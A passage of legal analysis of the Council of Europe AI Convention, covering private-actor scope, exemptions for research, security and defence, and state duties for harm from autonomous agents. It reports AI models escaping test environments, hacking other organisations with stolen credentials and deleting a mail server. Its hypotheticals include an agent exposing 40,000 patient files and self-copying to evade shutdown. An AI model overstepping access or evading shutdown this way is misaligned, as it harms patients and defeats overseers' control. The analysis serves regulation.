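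- Version C applied it to everyone in principle, but elsewhere in the text parties would only have to take steps "to address progressively risks and impacts" arising from private entities.

Like version B, the final text automatically applies the full Convention only to public authorities and those acting for them. The duty to address risks and impacts comes from version C, but without the word "progressively", so a party owes this duty as soon as the Convention binds it, even if its approach develops later.

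The two options emerged at the very end of the negotiations. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, a Council of Europe body made up of members of national parliaments. She describes the final stages in the Assembly's committee report *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024). Scope was the most disputed issue throughout. Shortly before the last session, negotiators added proposals that would have let states opt out of covering private companies. The drafting group, open only to potential parties, then replaced these with the system of declarations. Ævarsdóttir calls the result "à la carte" and complains that the full committee, where civil society groups could take part, had no meaningful discussion of it.

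According to the Council of Europe's brief *Meeting Report* (2024), the committee met in Strasbourg from 11 to 14 March 2024. Its chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asked everyone to be flexible enough to reach an agreement, and the committee approved the drafting group's revised text.

It is hard to establish which governments insisted on the compromise. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*, a news item from a civil society project, names the United States, Canada, Britain and Japan as supporters of an arrangement that would let states exempt private businesses from certain rules. But the committee's published documents do not include individual states' arguments, and in 2025 its secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory works were not publicly accessible. This confidentiality is normal for Council of Europe treaties, and the organisation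 rejected a proposal to publish its preparatory works in the 1960s.

This secrecy also makes the Convention harder to interpret, because lawyers can turn to the negotiating record when a treaty's wording is unclear. To interpret "other appropriate measures", they have only a few drafts, an earlier feasibility study and the Explanatory Report.

### The declarations so far

Three of the 21 signatories had made a declaration about private actors by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's record of the Convention.

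| Signatory | Date of declaration | Choice | What the declaration adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | First option | No further detail |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Second option | No specific measures |
| EU | 15 May 2026 | First option | Names three activities and the EU's AI Act |

The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, can wait until they ratify.

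Norway's declaration is the simplest, committing the country to applying Chapters II to VI to private actors without qualification. Ukraine's closely follows the Convention's description of the second option and does not mention any law, regulator or programme. Other states can see from it which option Ukraine has chosen but not how Ukraine will address the risks, even though Article 3(1)(b) requires a declaration to specify how a party intends to fulfil its duty. If other parties accept this as sufficient, they may have to wait for Ukraine's first report to learn more.

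The EU also chose the first option, but in narrower terms than Norway. It declared that it will use its AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, and that other EU law may also apply. The declaration does not mention developing AI systems, although the Convention's drafters listed development among the activities in a system's lifecycle.

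In many cases this omission will make little difference. If a company trains a model in Paris and sells it in the EU, the sale falls within the declaration, and rules about the sale can require the company to show how it trained and tested the model. If the company keeps the model for its own work in Paris, that could count as "using" it. It is less clear whether the declaration applies while the company is still training the model, or if the company trains the model in Paris but offers and uses it only outside the EU.

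The omission probably does not release the EU from its duty. Article 3(1)(b) covers all of a private actor's activities within the lifecycle except those exempted elsewhere in Article 3, such as some research and development. A declaration specifies how a party will fulfil the duty, and nothing in the article lets a party use it to narrow the duty. The committee report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe also notes that the Convention permits no reservations except one for federal states. On this reading, the EU must still address the risks from any development that Article 3 does not exempt, even if it does so through other measures. Nobody can test this interpretation until the Convention is in force.

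### Is the compromise a loophole?

Much of the criticism came in March 2024, as the negotiations were ending. In an open letter, civil society organisations and experts called on negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally, warning that leaving out the private sector would give companies "a blank check". A separate letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with US law, the United States should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to sacrifice safeguards they were prepared to establish.

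The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU authority, took part in the negotiations as a member of the EU's delegation. On the first day of the final session, the EDPS (2024) called the draft a potential "missed opportunity". The Committee of Ministers had asked for a treaty "of a transversal character", meaning one that cuts across sectors, and the EDPS argued that covering only public authorities and those acting for them would contradict that instruction. It also feared that the draft's provisions were so general that countries would apply the treaty differently.

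These critics were objecting to a proposal that would have excluded companies more completely than the final text does. The Convention as adopted is not limited to how governments use AI. But the EDPS's concern about uneven application still holds, because two parties can treat the same company's product quite differently and both may comply.

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions represents the official human rights bodies of European countries. At the end of the session, after the committee had examined the final draft, it objected that a separate approach for private actors, "including non-binding regulation, creates an important protection gap", because private companies develop and deploy many AI systems.

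The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe reached a similar conclusion on 18 April 2024. Its formal opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), called the different treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole" and "far from ideal for legal certainty". The Assembly urged all member states to choose the first option but did not propose changing Article 3(1). Ævarsdóttir had thought it unrealistic to expect governments to reopen the negotiations on this point. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention a month after the opinion, and Ukraine, a member state, has since chosen the second option.

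The Assembly also went too far in arguing that the compromise contradicts the principle that states must protect people from abuse by private actors. Article 3(1)(b) itself imposes a duty to act and expressly preserves every party's existing obligations. The loophole is that the Convention may add little to those obligations. A state that chooses the second option can cite measures it already had, and may not have to give people any of the specific protections in Chapters II to VI against a private company.

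The main argument for the compromise is that a flexible treaty can attract more countries. According to Stoyanova's account of the 2020 feasibility study that preceded the negotiations, states were likely to be more willing to join a framework convention than a more detailed one. Detailed rules for AI might also be premature, according to the study, and rigid ones could obstruct innovation. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe itself accepted that the drafters had to accommodate different legal and political traditions. Ævarsdóttir acknowledged that some negotiating states were not ready to cover both sectors equally. A modest commitment from the United States could protect more people than a strict one from countries with few AI developers.

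Supporters can also argue that the treaty may become stronger over time. Ævarsdóttir said the duty to report compensates for the different treatment of companies. She hoped that reports, pressure from other parties and a progressive interpretation by the Conference of the Parties would lead to improvements, including in non-member states that chose the second option.

The evidence for wider participation is mixed so far. Five countries outside Europe have signed the Convention: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. None has ratified it, and it is impossible to know which would have signed a stricter text.

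An opt-out could also have kept reluctant states involved without giving every party a free choice. Ævarsdóttir had been prepared to accept one, as long as any state using it still had to take appropriate steps to address the risks from private companies. That would have given the United States much the same freedom as the second option, while the full Convention would have applied to companies by default everywhere else.

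## Which private AI activities do the exemptions leave out?

The Convention leaves out national defence, research on AI systems "not yet made available for use" and, if a party wishes, activities that protect its national security. Of these, the research exemption matters most for private AI companies, because leading developers now use powerful models in their own work without releasing them. Whether the Convention covers that use depends partly on what "made available for use" means. The Convention's text and purpose favour covering it, but a government could defend the opposite view.

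### How the three exemptions differ

Article 3 of the Council of Europe Convention sets out the exemptions in three consecutive paragraphs.

| Exemption | Effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| National security, Article 3(2) | A party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention, but may choose to | The activity must comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes |
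| Research and development, Article 3(3) | The Convention "shall not apply" | The system must not yet be available for use, and testing must not have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence, Article 3(4) | The whole subject is outside the Convention | None |

Each exemption also removes the duty to address risks from private actors, whichever of the two options a party has chosen.

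The research exemption can end when a system becomes available for use. According to paragraph 34 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the system's design and development must then "in principle" comply with the Convention too. If a company builds a hiring tool and then sells it, a party's measures should also cover earlier choices, such as which data the company used for training. A developer that expects to release a system therefore has a reason to keep good records from the start. But this rule appears only in the Explanatory Report, and it cannot undo harm that has already happened.

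Some harmful research may also remain exempt until release. Article 3(1) limits the Convention to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so the research exemption matters only for research that could interfere with them. Article 3(3) brings "testing or similar activities" back in, but it does not mention collecting data or training a model. A company that copied millions of private messages to train a model could interfere with people's privacy before it tested anything. Data protection law might forbid this, but the Convention might not yet apply.

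### A model used only by its developer's staff

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system in its own work without releasing it to outsiders. For example, a company might train a powerful model, decide not to sell it and give it to its own engineers. For a year, the model might write code, run experiments and manage the company's servers, mostly without anyone approving each step.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that internal deployment is already important. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models at both companies that are far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve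 future frontier models for internal deployment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, Anthropic proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate computing power. It estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) rightly puts "leads" in quotation marks, because people still supervised the work and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. The figure also does not show how much of the work unreleased versions of Claude did.

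An outside assessment by the evaluation organisation METR also found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for METR's conclusions.

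### Is internal use "research"?

Article 3(3) exempts only "research and development activities". If the company in the example used its unreleased model to screen job applicants or monitor employees' messages, it would not be doing research, so the exemption would not apply. The party would have to address the risks to applicants and employees even though no outsider could use the model.

The meaning of "made available for use" therefore matters mainly for the development of the internal model and its use in AI research. These may account for much of what the model does at a company whose main business is developing AI.

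### Available to anyone, or only to outsiders?

A system might become "available for use" as soon as anyone can use it, including the developer's own staff, or only once people outside the company can. Neither the English text nor the French ("rendus disponibles à l'utilisation") specifies who the users must be.

As Stoyanova explains, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Interpreters cannot turn to the negotiating record for help because it is confidential.

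There are two good arguments for treating a system as made available only when outsiders can use it. First, making something available often means supplying it to someone else, and companies do not normally supply things to themselves. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report supports this meaning by listing "supply/making the systems available for use" as a single lifecycle activity, separate from deployment and operation. Second, researchers have to run a system to study it, so if every trial run made the system available, the exemption would cover almost nothing.

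The case for counting the developer's own staff is stronger, mainly because the same words apply to public authorities. Suppose a tax office builds a fraud-detection system for its own inspectors. If only outsiders counted, the system would never become available for use, however many taxpayers it flagged, and its development would remain exempt. Article 16's requirement to test systems, where appropriate, before making them "available for first use" would never apply to it either. This would be a strange result in a treaty whose strictest rules concern public authorities, and nothing in Article 3(3) defines availability for use differently for companies.

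The list of lifecycle activities can also support this interpretation. The list places deployment and operation after "making the systems available", so a model that engineers use every day would seem to have passed that stage. But the drafters noted that the stages need not follow in order, so the list is not conclusive.

The Convention's purpose also favours including staff. Its aim, stated in Article 1, is to make activities throughout the AI lifecycle consistent with human rights. The drafters chose this wide coverage partly so that the Convention could deal with future risks. If only outsiders counted, a company that considered a model too dangerous to sell could keep using it for AI research under the exemption, while a weaker model it sold would be covered. The debate Mills describes shows that this could happen.

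The exemption can still have meaning even if staff count as users. A sensible test would be whether people are studying the system or relying on it. Ten researchers looking for a model's weaknesses are still doing research on it, but once a thousand engineers use it to write the company's software, it is available for use in any ordinary sense. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as when engineers try out a model on real work and report its mistakes.

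No court or treaty body has decided the question. Once the Convention is in force, the Conference of the Parties could recommend an interpretation. The recommendation would not be binding, but parties should consider it in good faith. Until then, a government that wants to leave internal deployment unregulated has a plausible argument for doing so.

### When the model's job is to build another model

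AI research creates a further difficulty because one activity can involve two systems. Suppose engineers use an unreleased model, A, to write the training code for its successor, B. This work is part of both A's operation and B's development.

If use by staff counts as making a system available for use, A is available but B is not. A government could still argue that Article 3(3) exempts the whole activity as research on B. It would make more sense to consider each system's risks separately. If A might copy personal data from the company's servers or switch off a security check while it works, those risks come from operating A, and the party should address them. The design of B would remain exempt until B became available, unless testing it could interfere with people's rights.

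If only outsiders count as users, the exemption could cover the work on both models. The party could then rely only on the exception for "testing or similar activities", and it is unclear whether a year of routine coding is similar to testing. But if the engineers used a model that the company had already released, that model would be available for use under either interpretation.

A company can also let outsiders use a model through a product without giving them the model itself, which Mills mentions as a possible way forward. If customers' requests go to the model, it is probably available to outsiders. Publishing only the model's results does not give outsiders this access. For example, when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, the public received the proof but could not use the model.

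### A pre-release test with access to live systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI had not released the models and was evaluating their cyber capabilities at the time. *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the models breached Hugging Face autonomously during an internal test.

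The Convention did not bind the United States, but the incident shows how the exception for testing would work. A test loses the exemption if it is carried out in a way that has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, even if it causes no harm. A test in which a model could reach servers holding private messages or medical records would lose the exemption, even if the model never opened them. A test on an isolated copy with invented data would normally remain exempt.

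The incident also shows that a test may have more potential for harm than the developer's plan suggests, because a model may be able to escape an environment that was meant to be isolated. Article 3(3) refers to the test's potential, not to what the developer expected.

Someone has to assess a test's potential for harm before anyone can know whether it is exempt, but Article 16's risk assessment requirements do not apply to exempt research. To apply the exception reliably, a party would need to find out about dangerous tests in advance, for example by requiring developers to notify a regulator before giving an unreleased model access to outside networks. The Convention does not expressly require parties to do this.

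If a test is dangerous, the wording also leaves it unclear whether the Convention covers only that test or all research on the system. Covering only the test would fit the exception's focus on how developers carry out tests, but could leave out the training choices that made the test dangerous.

### A commercial model supplied to an intelligence agency

Suppose a company sells the same model to banks, hospitals and its country's intelligence agency. The agency uses it to search intercepted messages for signs of a terrorist plot, and the company adapts the model for this task.

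The national security exemption can cover both the agency's use and the company's adaptation, because under paragraph 32 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report it applies regardless of what type of entity carries out the activity. Without the exemption, the company would probably count as acting on behalf of a public authority, so the party would have to apply the whole Convention to the company's work.

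The exemption applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to protecting national security. The drafters kept dual-use systems within the Convention insofar as developers intend them for purposes other than national security. The Convention therefore still covers the sales to banks and hospitals and the development of the general model for those customers. It would also cover a police force's purchase of the model to investigate burglaries, because ordinary law enforcement falls outside the exemption unless national security is at stake.

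The Convention does not define national security, and a party does not have to declare that it is using the exemption. A government might argue that its leading AI company is so important to national security that all the company's work on advanced models is exempt. The rule on dual-use systems works well against this argument if the company is building a model for general sale, but less well if the company keeps the model for itself and shares it only with the government.

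The exemption may not cover a company that supplies a foreign agency, because Article 3(2) refers to a party's protection of "its" national security interests. If a British company supplied a US agency, the United Kingdom would have to show that the work protected British security as well. That might be easy to do between close allies, but not for every export.

Under Article 3(2), the activity is expected to comply with human rights law even when the exemption applies. According to the Explanatory Report, an activity that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. Depending on the party's treaty obligations, it may also have to be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The exemption would therefore not allow the agency to search everyone's messages without legal authority.

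### A model built for the armed forces

If a company builds a model to select targets for an army, the work is a matter relating to national defence and falls outside the Convention from design to retirement. Article 3(4) has no exception for dangerous tests, so the Convention would not cover even a trial that put nearby civilians at risk.

The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes national defence from the organisation's work. They added in the Explanatory Report that other international law may still cover military AI. For instance, the law of armed conflict restricts how an army may use the targeting model, and human rights law applies to some military activities.

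Mixed uses are harder to classify under the defence exemption than under the national security exemption, because the drafters discussed dual-use systems only in relation to national security. If an army adapted a model that companies also used for accounting, the Convention should still cover the accounting, because it is not a matter relating to defence. If a company built a model for the army and later sold it to hospitals, the Convention would cover the sale. It is uncertain whether the party would then have to examine the model's military development, because the drafters' rule about earlier design and development concerns the research exemption.

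### What still applies to exempt activities?

Activities exempt from the Convention are still subject to any other law that covers them. Article 21 preserves states' existing duties, including those under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exemption for research. The drafters also expected exempt research to follow human rights law, national law and recognised ethical and professional standards for science. A party can regulate exempt activities, although its own law may contain similar exemptions, as the EU's AI Act does.

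Two of the Convention's provisions also still apply to exempt research, because Article 3(3) is "without prejudice" to them. The exemptions for national security and defence, in Articles 3(2) and 3(4), contain no equivalent wording.

Article 13 calls on parties to enable, as appropriate, controlled environments where developers can build and test AI systems under official supervision. In a regulatory sandbox, for example, a company tries out a new system while a regulator watches and advises. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, such arrangements can cover training and live experiments, and some risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage". A controlled environment could therefore suit an unreleased model that its developer struggles to control. But Article 13 does not require companies to take part, and the words "called upon" and "as appropriate" leave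 parties considerable discretion.

Article 25(2) requires parties to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This information includes risks that have arisen "in research contexts and in relation to the private sector". If a British regulator learned that an unreleased model had escaped from a test environment, the United Kingdom, as a party, might have to warn the other parties even if the research was exempt.

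The duty in Article 25(2) is useful only if governments know what is happening inside companies, but the article does not require companies to tell them. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and let them report incidents, but the plan is voluntary. METR had extensive access to Anthropic, but had to let the company redact non-public information from its assessment. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Governments could exchange such information privately, but they would first need a national law or the company's consent to obtain it.

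## Does the duty reach harm that no person intended or directed?

The Convention's duty on states to regulate private companies covers harm that nobody intended, and probably also harm that nobody directed. A party must address the risks from what companies do with AI systems, and no article limits this duty to intended harm. If an AI agent takes a harmful step that no person asked for, the duty should still apply as long as a company designed, supplied or ran the agent. The duty is weaker when nobody is running the agent any more, or when no party can regulate the company.

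A lender may want its software only to predict which borrowers will default, then find that it rejects far more applicants from one ethnic group. The drafters clearly had such unintended harm in mind, because the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report discusses bias that enters a system "intentionally or inadvertently", including through errors as the system learns.

An AI system can cause harm that no person intended or directed when the system itself arrives at the harmful step. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to their owners, gives the example of an agent that a company instructs to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment, a method that no person chose.

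### Which wording supports coverage?

Article 16(1) of the Council of Europe Convention most clearly supports extending the duty to harm that no person intended or directed. It requires measures against "risks posed by artificial intelligence systems", regardless of what any person did or wanted. These measures must continue throughout a system's lifecycle and include monitoring, which makes most sense if a system may behave in ways its developer did not plan. The lifecycle includes operation, and Article 2 recognises that systems differ in their autonomy once they are in use.

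The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the drafters' commentary on the Convention, also supports this view. It gives autonomy and opacity as reasons why AI needs special safeguards, and acknowledges that even a system's designers often cannot retrace how it reached a particular result. Paragraph 103 adds that, where appropriate, human oversight should guarantee that a system has built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its human operator. The drafters had evidently considered systems that might act against limits set by their operators. But the paragraph is only a suggestion, and it explains Article 15, which concerns systems that significantly affect human rights.

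Articles 15 and 16 also apply to private companies only if a party has chosen the first option. For a party that has chosen the second, everything depends on Article 3(1)(b), whose wording is less helpful. That article and three other passages seem to assume that a person or company is behind every harmful act:

- Article 3(1)(b) covers risks arising from activities "by private actors". The French text, which has equal authority, refers to activities "menées" (carried out) by them. An AI system is not a private actor. In both languages, however, only the activity has to be the company's own. The risks and impacts need only arise from it.
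- Article 5(1) requires measures to prevent AI systems from being "used to undermine" democratic institutions, which implies a user with a purpose. It might not cover an agent that flooded a public consultation with invented comments because its instructions were to win support for a building project. Article 5(2), which protects democratic processes more generally, does not mention use and could fill this gap.
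- Article 16(2)(a) tells parties to take account of a system's "intended use". A company might conclude that it need assess only what its product is for. But the same provision mentions context, and the next one requires attention to the severity and probability of potential impacts. The drafters explained the phrase as a way to give parties flexibility in how they assess risk.
- Paragraph 68 of the Explanatory Report calls for the ability to trace actions "back to specific individuals or entities". This might suggest that untraceable harm falls outside the Convention. But the paragraph concerns accountability under Article 9, not which risks a state must prevent, and tracing an act to a company does not require proof that anyone there intended it.

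Of these four passages, only Article 5(1) gives a good reason to exclude undirected harm, and only from one specific duty.

### Is an agent's act anyone's activity?

Article 3(1)(b) can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, running an AI system is its operator's activity, so any harm the system causes while running is an impact arising from that activity. On the narrow reading, a step that the operator neither requested nor knew about is the system's own act and not anyone's activity, so the state has no duty to address it.

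The narrow reading has results that are hard to accept, although it follows the wording "by private actors" closely and would spare governments from having to answer for every strange event in a piece of software. The less a company supervised its agents, the less the state would have to do about them. For example, two companies might use the same agent to manage customers' accounts, but one has an employee approve each step and the other lets the agent work alone overnight. The state would have to address harm that the first company's employee approved, but not the same harm when the second company's agent caused it unsupervised.

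Excluding harm that no person intended or directed would defeat the Convention's aim of making AI activities consistent with human rights. It would also treat the AI system as an actor separate from its operator, a status the Convention does not give it. If a factory boiler explodes, the owner's activity is running the boiler, even if nobody intended the explosion. Likewise, nobody deliberately caused the methane explosion in *Öneryıldız*.

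The broad reading, by contrast, could extend too far. Suppose an agent writes an accurate chemistry lesson and, two years later, a stranger uses it to make a poison. It is not obvious that the death arises from running the agent, and the Convention provides no test of causation. Stoyanova shows that the drafters struggled with this. An early 2023 draft referred to AI systems "substantially informing decision-making" by public authorities, which set a minimum for how much the system had to contribute. The December 2023 draft described the connection between AI and harm in at least five ways, including "violations", "adverse impacts" and "unlawful harm or damage". The final Article 3 requires only that activities have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

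The due diligence standard in general human rights law can supply the missing limits. Stoyanova explains that a court considers the state's knowledge, whether its steps were reasonable, and causation, meaning whether better measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. These limits make the broad reading workable, and it fits the text better than the narrow one.

### Managing risk without a culprit

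The narrow reading may seem attractive because people often expect the law to start with a wrongdoer, as criminal law usually does. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts believe any criminal investigation into the recent break-ins by AI models would face an extremely high burden. The models acted autonomously, and there is no evidence that their developers designed them to hack into other networks.

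A duty to manage risk does not depend on anyone's guilt. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires states to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and also to manage risk by securing the related materials. A state could fail to secure them even if no one had tried to steal them. Article 3(1)(b) of the Convention is also a duty to manage risk. A party can fulfil it without convicting anyone, by requiring companies to restrict what their AI agents can access and checking that they do.

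This also limits how far a party can rely on its existing laws. In many countries, hacking is a crime only if someone knowingly gains access without permission. A government that relied on such a law alone would have no measure against an AI agent that broke into a network without any person's knowledge. The government would struggle to argue that it had addressed that risk, whichever option it had chosen.

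### How much must a government foresee?

Even on the broad reading, a state does not breach its duty by failing to prevent something it could not have known about. This test is hard to apply to AI agents because their developers often cannot predict what they will do. In July 2026, two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which the developers had not anticipated, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). A government could argue that a ministry should not be expected to foresee an incident that surprised the developer.

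Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes the event. Researchers already knew that an agent might exceed its permissions while pursuing a goal, though perhaps nobody could have predicted that these models would use stolen credentials to enter that company's servers. *Who Owns This Agent?*, which appeared two months earlier, lists "capability overreach" and harmful intermediate objectives among the ways agents can fail a well-meaning operator. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to.

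In *Öneryıldız*, the authorities needed to know that the tip could explode, not when it would. A court could similarly ask whether a government should have foreseen this kind of harm, rather than each step the agent took. A sensible test would be whether the known danger was specific enough to suggest a precaution. A regulator can't work out what to require just from knowing that an AI system might do something harmful. The danger that agents may use passwords they find passes this test, because companies can keep passwords out of their agents' reach.

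What is foreseeable also changes quickly. Tucker reports that since July, Anthropic has disclosed that its models hacked into three other organisations during testing. The director of the FBI has called autonomous attacks "the new frontier", and members of Congress have opened inquiries. A government that had never considered the risk might have had an excuse in early 2026, but it would struggle to find one now. It could still claim that a completely new type of behaviour had surprised it.

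That defence should be weaker if the government had not been monitoring for harm. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report acknowledges that AI will bring challenges "not yet foreseeable at the time of drafting", and under the first option, parties must provide for continued monitoring. If a regulator never asks companies for incident reports, its ignorance of a pattern in those incidents is part of the failure.

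No court has settled how these tests apply to AI agents. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the European Court of Human Rights had not decided any case about harm from the use of an AI system. Its closest judgments concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition, where a government had chosen to use the technology.

### An agent in a hospital

A hypothetical case shows what the duty would require if the Convention were in force and Norway, which has declared the first option, had ratified it. A company in Oslo runs an AI agent for a private hospital. The agent has to clear a backlog of referrals to outside specialists, but some of the files it needs are locked. It finds an administrator's password in an old maintenance log, opens the entire archive and puts 40,000 patient files on an unprotected web page where the specialists can read them. Nobody at the company or the hospital asked for this,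 and nobody notices for three days.

Each part of the story resembles a real event. OpenAI's models used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. At Meta, according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, an in-house agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had prompted it. A colleague followed the advice, which was partly wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view.

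In the hospital case, Norway's duty under Article 3(1)(b) applies. The company ran the agent, the hospital used it, and the publication arose from both activities. Because Norway chose the first option, it must have measures to protect personal data (Article 11), to assess and monitor the agent's risks (Article 16) and to make someone answerable for the harm (Article 9). It might require companies to give an agent access only to the files it needs, test whether it stays out of locked ones and log what it does. If the hospital were in Ukraine, which chose the second option, those articles would not apply to the two companies, but Ukraine would still have to address the risk another way. If the hospital were public, the whole Convention would apply in either country.

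Case law under the European Convention on Human Rights already supports the same conclusion. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the Strasbourg court found that Finland had violated Article 8 because a public hospital had not adequately protected a nurse's medical records from colleagues who were not treating her. The nurse could not prove that any of them had read her file. The court held that the chance to claim compensation afterwards was not enough, because the state should have ensured practical protection against unauthorised access. An AI agent that finds a stray password could also gain such access.

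A duty to punish someone for hacking would probably not cover this case, since no person knowingly broke in. Norway may also have met its duty despite the harm, for instance if its regulator inspected the company but the company hid a failed test. Which remedies the patients could then claim, and from whom, is a separate question.

### A copy that keeps running

Now suppose that the company shuts down its agent on the third day, but the agent has already copied itself to a rented server, where the copy keeps publishing files. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a system that keeps functioning without human oversight, as this copy does, could continue for a long time, and there is no technical obstacle to letting an AI system trade stocks through bank accounts it controls.

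Norway's duty still holds, because the copy results from how the company designed and ran the original. The lifecycle also includes retirement, and a company has not fully retired a system while a copy of it is still active. Norway could require companies to report escaped copies immediately and help find them. The business that rents out the server is less clearly covered at first, since it may believe its customer is a person. If it leaves the copy running after a regulator explains the situation, it is arguably taking part in the system's operation.

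However, duties that depend on an operator fail, because nobody is supervising the copy and so the state has no operator to order to do it better. If the Oslo company has gone bankrupt and the copy has rewritten much of its own code, the connection to any activity "by private actors" becomes weak, and the narrow reading is at its most plausible.

Older human rights law does not require that connection, because the right to life also covers non-human threats. Druzin and colleagues cite *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), which concerned mudslides. If the copy began changing patients' prescriptions, Norway would have to try to stop it for the same reason it would have to protect a town from a mudslide. The published files threaten privacy rather than life, so a court would have to extend this reasoning to Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. That seems a modest step, but no court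 has taken it for an AI system without an operator.

### Several companies' agents

In another version, three agents cause the leak together. The hospital's agent creates a private link to the archive for an insurer. The insurer's agent, checking claims, asks for wider access and gets it. A laboratory's agent then copies the files to a public page because its storage is full. Each company tested its agent alone and found nothing wrong.

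This is a version of what business ethicists call the problem of many hands, in which a company causes harm but so many people contributed that no individual is clearly responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to groups of interacting AI agents. *Agents of Chaos* similarly warns that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and becomes hard to assign clearly.

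The state's duty does not weaken when more companies are involved. Article 3(1)(b) refers to activities by private actors in the plural, and nothing in it requires a risk to come from a single company. Norway has authority over all three companies and is the only party involved that can oblige them to cooperate. It could require agents to identify themselves to each other, companies to keep compatible logs, and anyone connecting agents to a medical archive to test the combination.

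The usual method of managing risk one system at a time may fail here. Article 16(2)(d) refers to the lifecycle of "the artificial intelligence system", so a party that simply passed this wording on to companies could receive three good assessments and still miss the danger. Individual accountability under Article 9 would also be difficult, though not impossible. A legislature could make all three companies liable to the patients and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

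A fourth participant might intend the harm, such as a criminal who tricks the hospital's agent with a false instruction hidden in an email. *Who Owns This Agent?* treats the attacker as the immediate cause but still holds the operator's account responsible for the session. The state's duty would not change much, because a company can guard against manipulation and a regulator can require it to.

### An operator outside the Convention

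Finally, suppose the company running the original agent is in California. The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, so it has no duty under Article 3(1)(b), and Norway cannot send inspectors to the company's offices.

Norway's own duty covers the part of the problem it can control. The hospital is a private actor in Norway, and its use of the agent is an activity within the AI system's lifecycle. Norway can therefore require certain safeguards before hospitals give foreign agents access to patient files. Data protection law may also apply to the American company directly. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Norway also applies and which can cover companies outside the EU. It is less certain whether Norway could collect a fine.

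The duty is much weaker if the hospital never used the agent. An agent working for an American customer might break into the archive from outside, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Nobody in Norway would then have carried out any AI activity. Article 3(1)(b) has no territorial limit, so Norway should still address the risk, but it could do little except make hospitals secure their networks and ask the US government for help. Under Article 25, parties are only "encouraged" to involve states outside the Convention when they exchange information.

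The United States probably would not owe the Norwegian patients anything under other human rights law. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state must address threats to life that begin on its territory and cause harm elsewhere. They rely on a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad. They think this principle clearly extends to AI, but the opinion concerned the environment, and the US government rejects similar claims about its obligations under the UN covenants. The argument also requires a threat to life, so it might help the patients if the agent had altered drug doses, but not if it had only published files.

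### Do autonomous systems leave a gap in responsibility?

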